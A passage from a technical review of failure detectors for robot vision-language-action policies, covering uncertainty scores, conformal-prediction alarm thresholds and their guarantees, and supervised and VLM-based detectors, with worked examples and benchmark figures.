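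The same benchmark shows that a score can work well with one policy and poorly with another. Of the six detectors tested, STAC had the largest average area under the precision-recall curve with X-VLA, at 1.00, and the smallest with π0.5, at 0.45. An engineer who chose STAC for its results with X-VLA could end up with the worst of the six detectors after switching to π0.5.

VLA-FAIL adds very little delay. One cycle of X-VLA took 139 milliseconds with the detector and 136 without it, compared with 78 and 77 for π0.5. STAC and action-chunk entropy were too slow to run live on these models even with 32 samples, so the researchers evaluated them on recordings. They acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. They also say that VLA-FAIL offers no formal safety guarantee and cannot be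 the only safeguard for robots working around people.

### Disagreement between versions of a policy

Sampling several plans from one policy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data would not remove, such as the choice between two equally good routes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. For example, a policy trained without glass teapots might have no sound basis for choosing how to grip one. Epistemic uncertainty should be the better warning of failure, but sampling from a single policy doesn't isolate it.

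One way to estimate how unusual a situation is is to train several policies on the same data and compare them. They should agree where the data determine what to do, so disagreement suggests an unusual situation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compare the directions that separately trained flow-matching policies give while turning noise into a movement. They report accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing detectors. This method requires training and running at least two large models.

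*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a second model. It makes four copies of a trained VLA and adds small random changes to some of the weights in each. At every cycle, the original and the copies plan from the same image and the same starting noise, and the arm carries out only the original's plan. The score is the variance between the five plans, averaged over all the planned steps and directions of movement. For example, the variance is 0.4 if the five versions put the gripper at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm, and 16 if they put it at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 cm.

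They tested π0.5 in 6,000 simulated rollouts with objects moved, surroundings changed or objects altered in appearance. The new score had the highest average AUROC, at 0.866, followed by action-chunk entropy at 0.843 and ordinary sampling from one policy at 0.814. The two embedding-based scores did worse, at 0.736 for RND and 0.625 for PCA-kmeans. The new score's average balanced accuracy was 0.760. In one failure, the arm picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been during training, and the score crossed its threshold before the arm set the bowl down.

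The order changed when Lee and Har tested a real robot. They trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup, in 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts. RND reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the new score. They suggest that unfamiliarity may be a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting. A household robot with hundreds of tasks would be closer to the simulation in that respect.

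Lee and Har call their method training-free, but they used labelled failures to choose how strongly to alter the weights. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where a strength of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.400, which is worse than guessing. They needed 10 failed rollouts with the green cup to find the right setting, so the detector still requires some examples of failure.

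## Setting the alarm threshold and what its guarantee covers

Even a detector with a good anomaly score misses most failures if its alarm threshold is too high. Many recent detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit how often one kind of error occurs, usually false alarms. Limiting missed failures in the same way requires examples of failure.

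### Why a fixed threshold fails

Scores rise and fall even when a rollout goes well, so the feeding robot's first detector varied its threshold with progress. A fixed threshold has to be above the normal peak, which may come when the gripper's fingers close on a mug and hide part of it. If the mug slips later, the score can be double what is usual for that stage and still be below the threshold.

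Xu and colleagues tried both kinds of threshold with STAC, the score that compares successive plans. Alarms came earlier with the threshold that varied over the rollout in all eight combinations of task and camera position. On Square, the average alarm came after 119 steps instead of 352. Accuracy, measured as a weighted average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, improved in five of the eight combinations and doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 on Square. But it fell from 0.26 to 0.05 on Can with the raised camera, so some of the earlier alarms were probably false.

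Designers had to choose how many standard deviations the feeding robot's detector would allow. Conformal prediction calculates that margin from the error rate designers will accept.

### An argument from ranks

Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful rollouts, and we record the highest anomaly score from each. If the next successful rollout takes place under the same conditions and nothing else sets it apart from the first 19, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so setting the alarm threshold at the largest of the 19 earlier scores gives a 5% chance of a false alarm on that rollout.

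The argument requires the rollouts to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With *n* old numbers and no ties, the new number is no larger than the *k*-th smallest old one with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). To keep false alarms at or below a level α, the engineer chooses

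*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

### Building the band

A rollout produces a whole series of scores, so the engineer first has to reduce it to one number. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, worked out how to do this for curves in general and applied it to records of children's growth. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to robots:

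1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. At each step *t*, average the scores of the first group to get μ_*t*.
2. Measure the spread *s*_*t* in the first group, which is the largest distance between any of its rollouts and the average at that step. If the group is large enough, leave out its most extreme rollouts.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest scaled excess, *D* = the maximum over all steps of (score_*t* − μ_*t*) / *s*_*t*.
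4. Put these values of *D* in order and take the *k*-th smallest as the width *h*. The threshold at each step is η_*t* = μ_*t* + *h* · *s*_*t*.

The table shows an invented example with four stages and an α of 20%. The first group contains two rollouts, one with scores of 1, 4, 1.5 and 4 and the other with scores of 3, 8, 2.5 and 6. The second group contains four rollouts.

| | Reach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Largest scaled excess |
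|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of first group | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | |
| Spread of first group | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Rollout A | 2.5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout B | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Rollout C | 1 | 9 | 2.2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Rollout D | 2.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Alarm threshold | 3.5 | 9 | 2.75 | 6.5 | |

Here *k* is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so *h* is the fourth smallest excess, 1.5. If a mug slips while the arm carries it and the score reaches 4, the detector raises an alarm because the threshold at that stage is 2.75. A fixed threshold would have to be at least 9 to avoid raising an alarm on rollout C, so it would miss the slip.

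The appendix by Xu and colleagues reverses the sign of the excess in step 3, giving it as average minus score. This measures how far a rollout falls below the average, which is irrelevant to an upper threshold. Diquigiovanni and colleagues use the absolute difference because their band has both an upper and a lower edge, so the sign doesn't matter. In the invented case, the reversed formula gives excesses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so *h* would be 1. The thresholds would then be 3, 8, 2.5 and 6, and two of the four successful rollouts, B and C, would raise false alarms. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, because the paper's stated guarantee is the one that score minus average provides.

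Taking the largest excess over the whole rollout prevents false alarms from accumulating across steps. If an engineer set a separate 5% threshold at each of 40 steps and the steps were independent, 87% of successful rollouts would cross at least one of them. Taking the largest excess also makes each rollout count as a single example, so the scores within it can depend on each other in any way.

Rajaprakash and colleagues use this kind of band for a detector trained on failures, as do Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*.

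### What is guaranteed

If new successful rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration ones, at most a share α of them will raise a false alarm at any point. Diquigiovanni and colleagues give the exact rate when there are no ties as ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋ / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of rollouts that set the width. Xu and colleagues used 629 rollouts for this on Square, which gives a rate of 31/630, or 4.9%.

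The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts. If the score were a random number unrelated to what the robot was doing, a 5% band would still meet its guarantee on false alarms, but it would miss about 95% of failures. People near a robot that carries hot drinks need a separate limit on missed failures.

Even the limit on false alarms holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows this on a toy problem, where detectors set by conformal prediction met the limit on average but many individual ones exceeded it. If the threshold is the largest of 19 calibration values, the chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the chance that it is above 10% is 0.90¹⁹,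 or about 14%. A household with one robot has only one threshold, so its false-alarm rate could be above the limit.

### How many rollouts a band needs

With few calibration rollouts, the *k* in the formula can be larger than *n*. At α = 5% and *n* = 18, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 values. Diquigiovanni and colleagues note that the band is then unlimited, so the detector never raises an alarm. Calibration needs at least 1/α − 1 rollouts, which is 9 for α = 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%, in addition to the rollouts used for the average.

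Xu and colleagues report a level of 5% throughout, but they set the width of five of their eight real-robot bands from fewer than 19 rollouts (12, 13, 14, 14 and 18). They used an ordinary 95% quantile, which is always finite but can't exceed the largest excess. The theory therefore supports a false-alarm rate of at best 1 in 13 (7.7%) with 12 rollouts and 1 in 19 (5.3%) with 18. Those five bands don't have the 5% guarantee, though the shortfall is small beside the other uncertainties in a test on 20 or 50 rollouts. For one of them, the average in step 1 came from only four rollouts. A poor average doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the band wider than necessary, which causes more misses.

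### When the setting changes

A new towel or a new kitchen can break the exchangeability assumption. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of calibrating for such changes, using successful runs either from familiar conditions only or from the changed conditions.

In simulation, the familiar-only bands still worked when the camera was raised, but on the real robots they often didn't work in altered settings. In some of those settings, the detector flagged most rollouts when it used these bands with most of the scores, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Such a detector catches nearly every failure, but that doesn't show it can tell failures from successes.

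Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these alarms were reasonable. Successful runs in the altered settings were often slow or jittery, and perhaps should have counted as failures.

Calibrating in the new setting restores the guarantee if there are enough successes. The policy succeeded in 58% of rollouts with the crumpled towel, so collecting 19 successes for the width and 6 for the average would take about 43 attempts, about 18 of which would fail. The robot would have no valid threshold during those attempts. The new band would also treat slow and jittery movement as normal, so it could miss failures that look similar.

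Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested the same kind of band on new tasks. They used a large set of simulated tasks and a score learned partly from failures. They set the limit on false alarms at 20%, but the band stayed within it on unseen tasks in only 3 of 14 runs.

### Guarantees on missed failures

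The rank argument also applies to failures. Suppose an engineer has recorded 19 failed rollouts and noted the highest score in each. A new failure from the same conditions has a 1 in 20 chance of peaking below all 19, so a fixed threshold just below the lowest recorded peak misses at most 5% of failures on average.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed this approach for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). One possible use they list is a warning when a robotic barista may spill hot coffee. Their slightly more conservative proof requires more than 1/ε − 1 failures to keep the miss rate below ε. They recommend about 1.5/ε − 1, or 29 failures for a 5% limit.

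The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of simulated grasps. A neural network estimated the probability that a grasp would succeed, and the system issued a warning when the estimate was too low. With a 5% limit on misses, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms in 11% of successful ones. The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, because the guarantee holds even when the estimates are bad. But the detector became useless, since it now issued warnings for between 90% and 95% of successful grasps.

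Too few recorded failures cause a similar problem. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system relies only on how a new score ranks among *T* recorded failures, and may miss at most a fraction ε of failures, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − (1 + *T*)ε. With 9 recorded failures and a 5% limit on misses, at least half of all successes would raise an alarm.

They also point out that misses may come in clusters. Clustering matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous moment in a lifetime, but it matters to a company with a large fleet. It also matters to the maker of household robots that all run one policy, because those robots tend to share their errors. In the paper's driving tests, misses were not strongly clustered. But each random split included only one trajectory from each scene, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that repeats the same task in the same kitchen.

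Feldman and colleagues reduce the work of collecting failures. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The detector stores the robot's state at each of those moments and later raises an alarm whenever the current state comes within a threshold distance of a stored one. Conformal prediction sets the threshold. The method works with about 25 unsafe examples, which would allow a limit on the miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. The alarms also depend on how cautious the person was, so if that person always stops the robot before the mug is over someone's lap, the detector tends to raise its alarm at that point too. The experiments used small drones and don't show whether the approach works for an arm with cameras and soft objects.

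Farid and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for nearly every training set, rather than on average. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a predictor's error on new examples by its error in training plus a margin:

margin = √[(KL + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)].

*N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and KL measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. Even if KL is zero, the margin at δ = 1% is about 27 percentage points with 50 examples and 3 points with 5,000. The method therefore needs far more data than conformal prediction.

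They applied it to an arm that had to lift one of three mugs from a table. A rollout failed if the mug stayed on the table or if the gripper hit it with more than 20 newtons before grasping. They trained the predictor on 10,000 simulated scenes, using half of them to find a good starting point, and tested it with three policies of different quality. The real-robot column comes from 30 attempts per policy with real mugs.

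| Policy | Failure rate in simulation | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Middle | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| Worst | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The real robot slightly exceeded the limit in the middle row. This could be due to chance or to differences between the simulated and real scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

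A limit on the overall error rate, like plain accuracy, can hide many misses. For the best policy, a predictor that missed 70% of failures and raised no false alarms would be wrong 8.7% of the time, which is exactly the guaranteed limit. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms. These bounds depend on how many examples of the rarer outcome the training data contain, so a robot that rarely fails would need a very large number of rollouts.

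Podolinsky and colleagues limit both errors at once with a method called Learn-then-Test. It tests each candidate threshold on recorded successes and failures, counting a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before the onset. It then calculates how likely such good results would be if the true error rates were over their limits, and keeps the threshold only if they would be very unlikely. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, and the engineer learns that the detector cannot deliver the requested rates.

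Each of their 14 runs had 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes for calibration, but the guarantees were still weak. With false alarms limited to 20%, the highest catch rate the method could certify in at least half the runs was 35%, so up to 65% of failures could be missed or caught too late. With a 10% limit, it certified nothing. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where the method returned a threshold, and at the 20% limit the detector caught 58% of failures in time. On unseen tasks at that setting, the false-alarm limit held in five of seven runs and the certified catch rate held in four. The researchers' real-robot data had only 12 to 14 successes per run for calibration, too few for the method to certify any such pair of limits.

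### Choosing the level

For a given score, fewer misses mean more false alarms. In the invented case, raising α from 20% to 40% would lower *h* from 1.5 to 1.2 and the threshold during the carry from 2.75 to 2.6. A slip that scores 2.7 would then set off an alarm, but so would the successful rollout C, whose grasp scores 9 against a new threshold of 8.4. Luo and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their grasping system, where allowing 10% misses instead of 5% reduced false alarms from 11% to 4%.

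Xu and colleagues tried ten levels of α between 1% and 10%. In simulation, higher levels caught more failures but also flagged more successes. On the real robots, the level made much less difference because there were so few calibration rollouts. With 12 rollouts, every level below 7.7% requires a value larger than any recorded, so a detector that uses the largest recorded excess instead has the same threshold at 1% as at 5%. An engineer who lowers α to reduce false alarms, or raises it slightly for safety, may therefore leave the threshold unchanged.

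Podolinsky and colleagues report results for a wider range of levels. The table shows averages over their 14 runs for the time-varying band, under the same rule that an alarm must come by the onset.

| Chosen limit on false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 33.9% | 14.9% | 26.3% |
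| 20% | 18.0% | 54.4% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 90.6% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

On familiar tasks, the average false-alarm rate stays just below the chosen limit. But a limit of 10% leaves about two thirds of failures undetected at their onset. To catch nine in ten, the robot would have to raise an alarm in half of its successful rollouts. That many false alarms might be acceptable for the few seconds when a full mug is above someone's legs, but would hardly be acceptable for a whole day of chores.

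On new tasks, the tradeoff between false alarms and detected failures is worse at every level. At the 50% limit, the detector raises an alarm in 83% of successes and catches 87% of failures in time, so an alarm barely helps predict whether the robot is about to fail.

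## Detectors that learn from failures or judge by meaning

One-class detectors treat anything unlike a successful run as a failure. This is a poor assumption for a VLA, because its owner will ask for tasks nobody recorded, and a new task looks unfamiliar from the first camera image even if the robot does it perfectly. The two main alternatives researchers have tried are supervised detectors, which learn from examples of failure as well as success, and vision-language models (VLMs), which can judge from the camera images whether the robot is doing what its instruction asks.

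### Signs of failure inside the policy

Before a VLA outputs a movement, its last layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. *SAFE* (2025) reports that in one VLA, the activations moved into the same region when a rollout was failing, across ten simulated tasks. In one rollout, they entered it when the robot dropped a pot. A detector trained to recognise the region on some tasks might therefore work on others.

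The SAFE detector condenses the activations at each step into one list *e* and passes it to a small neural network *g*, which gives the step a value between 0 and 1. The simpler of its two versions adds these values up:

*s*_*t* = *g*(*e*_1) + *g*(*e*_2) + … + *g*(*e*_*t*).

One version adds up the network's scores for each step, and training raises this total for failed rollouts and lowers it for successful ones. If the network gives 0.1 to an ordinary step and 0.9 to a step after the robot has dropped something, fifteen ordinary steps add up to 1.5, while ten ordinary steps and five bad ones add up to 5.5. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. A conformal band sets the alarm threshold for both. Training takes less than a minute and scoring takes under a millisecond per step, so most of the work is collecting the failures.

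The researchers tested SAFE on tasks missing from its training data. In simulation, the simpler version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on these tasks. The best distance score reached 0.74, logpZO 0.71 and RND 0.66, even though the researchers had adapted all three to use examples of failure too. The real-robot test covered 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and no detector exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. The researchers suspect that the real tasks varied so much that their failures had little in common.

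In the simulated tests, the LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts last longer, and a detector that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers scored every rollout of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. The same precaution matters when judging other detectors.

### Training on altered scenes

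SAFE's threshold depends on calibration rollouts that resemble the robot's later ones. For SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues kept SAFE's design but changed its data. They ran the policy again with irrelevant objects in the scene or a reworded instruction, and on the real robot they also used cluttered backgrounds and new objects. They added these rollouts to the training data, the calibration data or both.

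The table gives their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
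| Altered rollouts in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every column, but with π0 on the real robot, a program that always predicted failure had a much higher F1 than either. That program's F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed, and always predicting failure gives a high F1 when failures are that common. The detectors' figures are also averages over nine alarm levels, some of them strict enough to miss many failures. Even so, relying on SAFECAST near people would be hard to justify.

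More encouragingly, a detector trained on altered scenes in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts did better than one that used only real rollouts. Failures in simulation don't break anything or injure anyone, so this approach could make supervised detectors much cheaper to build.

### Using only the planned movements

SAFE and SAFECAST need access to the policy's activations, which the maker of a commercial model may not provide. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the movements that the policy outputs. Their detector computes two numbers for each action chunk. One is the average squared difference between the new chunk and the overlapping part of the previous one, much like the consistency score in VLA-FAIL. The other is the size of the whole chunk:

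magnitude = √(sum of the squares of all the planned movements).

For example, planned movements of 3 and 4 units have a magnitude of 5, and movements of 6 and 8 have a magnitude of 10. The researchers argue that large corrections often come before a failure. A small LSTM takes both numbers and the elapsed time as input. It starts from a numerical summary of the instruction, so it can allow for larger movements in some tasks than in others.

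Huang and colleagues judged the detectors on the first quarter of each rollout, when an alarm would be most useful. On unseen tasks in four simulated settings, ActProbe's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76, while the simpler version of SAFE scored between 0.59 and 0.71. Elapsed time may have contributed to these results. If successful rollouts end early and failed ones run to the time limit, the first quarter of a failed rollout ends later, and a detector that receives the time as an input can use that difference to predict failure.

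Like other detectors that rely on movements, ActProbe can miss a failure in which the robot moves smoothly, such as when an empty gripper follows its usual route. The elapsed time might eventually raise ActProbe's score.

### When does a failure begin?

SAFE, SAFECAST and ActProbe learn from one label per rollout. If the robot works well for 20 seconds and then drops the mug, that label marks the 20 good seconds as failure too. In *FailureSpot*, Ma and colleagues argue that this blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour and makes alarms come too early or too late. Labelling every step by hand would solve the problem but take a lot of work, which they reduce in two stages.

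First, a program gives each step a rough label between 0 and 1, based on how much successive action chunks disagree and how large the movements are. The detector, which reads the policy's activations, trains on these labels. People then label the steps of only those rollouts about which the detector is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of its failure probability *p*, averaged over the rollout:

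−*p* · ln *p* − (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.20 when *p* is 0.95, so the first kind of rollout would go to a person before the second.

The researchers want the rough labels to identify both frozen arms, whose movements are unusually small, and thrashing arms, whose movements are unusually large. But the program combines everything into one weighted sum, in which a larger value means more evidence of failure. That sum can hardly be high for both kinds of failure, so the labels for one kind will probably be misleading unless a person corrects them.

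Podolinsky and colleagues treat the good seconds before a failure in nearly the opposite way. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on exactly those steps as examples of failure and discard everything after the onset. They reason that a detector trained on the aftermath learns what a dropped mug looks like, when it should learn what a mug looks like just before it drops. On their largest set of tasks, detectors trained with other ways of labelling caught fewer failures in time. The two approaches differ partly because FailureSpot is designed to locate a failure and VLA-TuG is designed to predict one. Prediction is more useful when a failure could hurt someone, such as a person sitting under a mug of tea.

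Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether several detectors raised an alarm at or before the onset of failure. Their score is the area under the curve of failures caught in time against false alarms, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score roughly 20. All rows except the last are for unseen tasks.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | New task | New combination of familiar parts | New skill | Real robot |
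|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, LSTM version | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | – |
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| VLA-TuG on familiar tasks | 75.1 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 47.6 |

VLA-TuG's lead was clearest when the robot needed a skill missing from the training data. On the real robot, neither SAFE nor VLA-TuG did much better than chance on an unseen task. The rankings should be read with some caution, because VLA-TuG's developers ran the comparison and a Gemini model marked the failure onsets from video. But the drop from familiar to unseen tasks is too large and too consistent for either of these to explain.

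### Naming the failure and trusting the alarm

VLA-TuG also tries to identify the kind of failure, choosing from ten categories such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress. A robot could try again after a predicted bad grasp, but it should stop if it is about to put a mug down on someone's hand. The researchers measured the detector's accuracy on each category, averaged the results, and compared that average with the score from always guessing the most common category. In simulation, the detector scored up to 149% higher than this baseline on familiar tasks and up to 79% higher on unseen ones. On the real robot, it scored 171% higher on familiar tasks but only 8% higher on unseen ones.

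These percentages make the results sound better than they are. If all ten kinds occur in a test, always guessing the same one scores 10%. A 79% improvement over that is about 18% correct, and an 8% improvement is about 11%. The feeding robot's detector had the same trouble in Henry Evans's home.

Because VLA-TuG's calibration limits both kinds of error, it also gives a lower limit on the share of alarms that are correct. If a share *p* of rollouts fail, the detector catches at least a share β of them, and at most a share α of successes raise a false alarm, then

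share of alarms that are correct ≥ *p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α).

In simulation, this limit was between 58% and 71%, but more than half of the calibration rollouts were failures. With β = 35%, α = 20% and *p* = 57%, the formula gives 70%. For a household robot that fails at 5% of its tasks, the same α and β give 8%, so more than nine in ten of the detector's alarms could be false.

### Predicting what the camera will show

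*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to catch contextual anomalies, such as a mug that is still on the counter after the arm has tried to lift it. A world model is a network that predicts what the camera will show if the robot makes certain movements. At each cycle, it receives eight recent images and the planned action chunk, and outputs its prediction as a list of 1,408 numbers. A second network, a Transformer, reads all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score. This second network learns from whole-rollout labels and needs no access to the policy's activations.

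The table gives balanced accuracy on three simulated sets of tasks of increasing length. The lengths are averages over successful rollouts.

| | LIBERO-Long (253 steps) | ManiSkill-Long (1,484 steps) | BEHAVIOR-1K (8,557 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| One-class detector of Xu and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

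The researchers reported each detector's results at the alarm level that worked best for it, which makes all the detectors look better than they are. The one-class detectors did reasonably well on the shortest tasks. The detector of Xu and colleagues scored slightly higher there than Foresight on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alarm level, at 0.90 against 0.89. On household chores lasting thousands of steps, the one-class detectors performed close to chance. Memory of earlier steps seems to be important. On real robots, a version of Foresight that judged each step separately had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, while the Transformer's was between 0.79 and 0.93.

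A detector that doesn't look inside the policy could in principle keep working after the owner installs a new policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real arm. A detector trained on rollouts of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. They suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. When the task was to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, π0.5 might miss the lion, take the banana and come back for the lion. ACT tended to fail after missing the lion, so a detector trained only on ACT could mistake a recovery for a failure. The researchers also warn that the world model may be too slow for tasks that require quick reactions.

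### Learning a fault from one example

All supervised detectors need examples of failure, so somebody has to let the robot fail. People are least willing to stage dangerous failures, so these will often be missing from the training data. A detector could get around this by learning the faults it has seen and also treating unfamiliar images as suspect. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, built in Prague and Delft for an arm with a camera near its gripper.

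A neural network condenses each image into 12 numbers, to which the detector adds the elapsed time. A Gaussian process then compares the result with images that a person has labelled safe (0) or risky (1). It gives an estimate μ, based on the labels of similar images, and an uncertainty σ, which grows as the new image becomes less like any of them. The risk score is

*r* = μ + σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

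and the arm pauses when *r* exceeds 0.5. Suppose an image close to several safe ones gives μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, so *r* is 0.15. An image that resembles a known fault might give μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, so *r* is 1. If a hand appears for the first time, μ stays near zero because nothing similar has a label, but σ might be 0.8, and the arm pauses. A person then labels the image, and the detector learns from the answer.

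Vanc and colleagues tested the detector on picking up a peg, putting it down and opening a small door, using only 18 training runs in total. On the door task, it detected every fault of the kinds it had been trained on, with one false alarm. It also reacted to hands and tangled cables, which were absent from its training. An ordinary neural network trained on the same labels did not recognise these consistently.

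However, the task was much easier than monitoring a VLA, because the arm replayed a fixed path under laboratory lighting and the camera's view hardly varied between successful runs. The detector still raised false alarms when its image network reproduced a scene badly. When the researchers condensed the images into more than 16 numbers, the detector became uncertain about nearly everything, even familiar scenes. With a policy that takes a different route each time, the detector might make the arm pause constantly.

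The table compares the supervised detectors. The figures use different measures and tests, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Examples needed | Access to the policy | Performance outside its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures, one label per rollout | Activations | AUROC 0.78 on unseen simulated tasks, at most 0.64 on real ones |
| SAFECAST | The same, plus rollouts in altered conditions | Activations | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 with two policies in changed real scenes |
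| ActProbe | Successes and failures, one label per rollout | Planned movements | AUROC 0.71 to 0.76 on unseen simulated tasks |
| FailureSpot | Many unlabelled rollouts, a few labelled step by step | Activations, plus planned movements for training | Early-detection area of 20 to 45 on unseen simulated tasks |
| VLA-TuG | Failures labelled with their onset and kind | Activations | Early-detection area of 39 to 48 on unseen simulated tasks, 26 on a real one |
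| Foresight | Successes and failures, plus rollouts to train the world model | Planned movements | AUROC 0.56 to 0.94 when moved to another policy on a real arm |
| ILeSiA | One fault-free demonstration and one example per fault | None, but the path must be fixed | Reacted to new objects and hands in one laboratory set-up |

### Asking a model whether the task is going well

Unlike these detectors, a VLM has learned from text and images on the internet that a mug is for holding tea and that tea doesn't belong on the carpet. It may therefore recognise a failure that nobody has shown it, and it could also ignore a harmless change such as a new tablecloth.

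STAC's main weakness is that it misses policies that fail while keeping to their plans, so Agia adds a VLM to catch them. The combined system, called Sentinel, needs no examples of failure. STAC detects erratic movement, while the VLM uses a description of the task and camera images from the rollout so far to assess whether the robot is still making progress. For example, if the arm moves an empty gripper towards a plate, the VLM could detect that the bowl is still on the table.

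The VLM's judgement limits how well Sentinel works. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in 13 models, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Each model received the instruction and the recording and had to say whether the attempt succeeded. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests used staged or artificially edited ones.

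The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B was close behind at 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.69. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 3 Flash, which is from 2025, is among the strongest models now available, so newer ones may do better. Scores varied more between data sources than between the leading models. On one set of staged failures, Gemma reached 0.95. On recordings of contact-heavy assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model exceeded 0.60. Gemma scored slightly higher in later runs, reaching 0.65 when the researchers blacked out all but the relevant part of the image.

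### Specialists that do worse than their base models

Five of the models were VLMs further trained to detect robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each with the general model it came from.

| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

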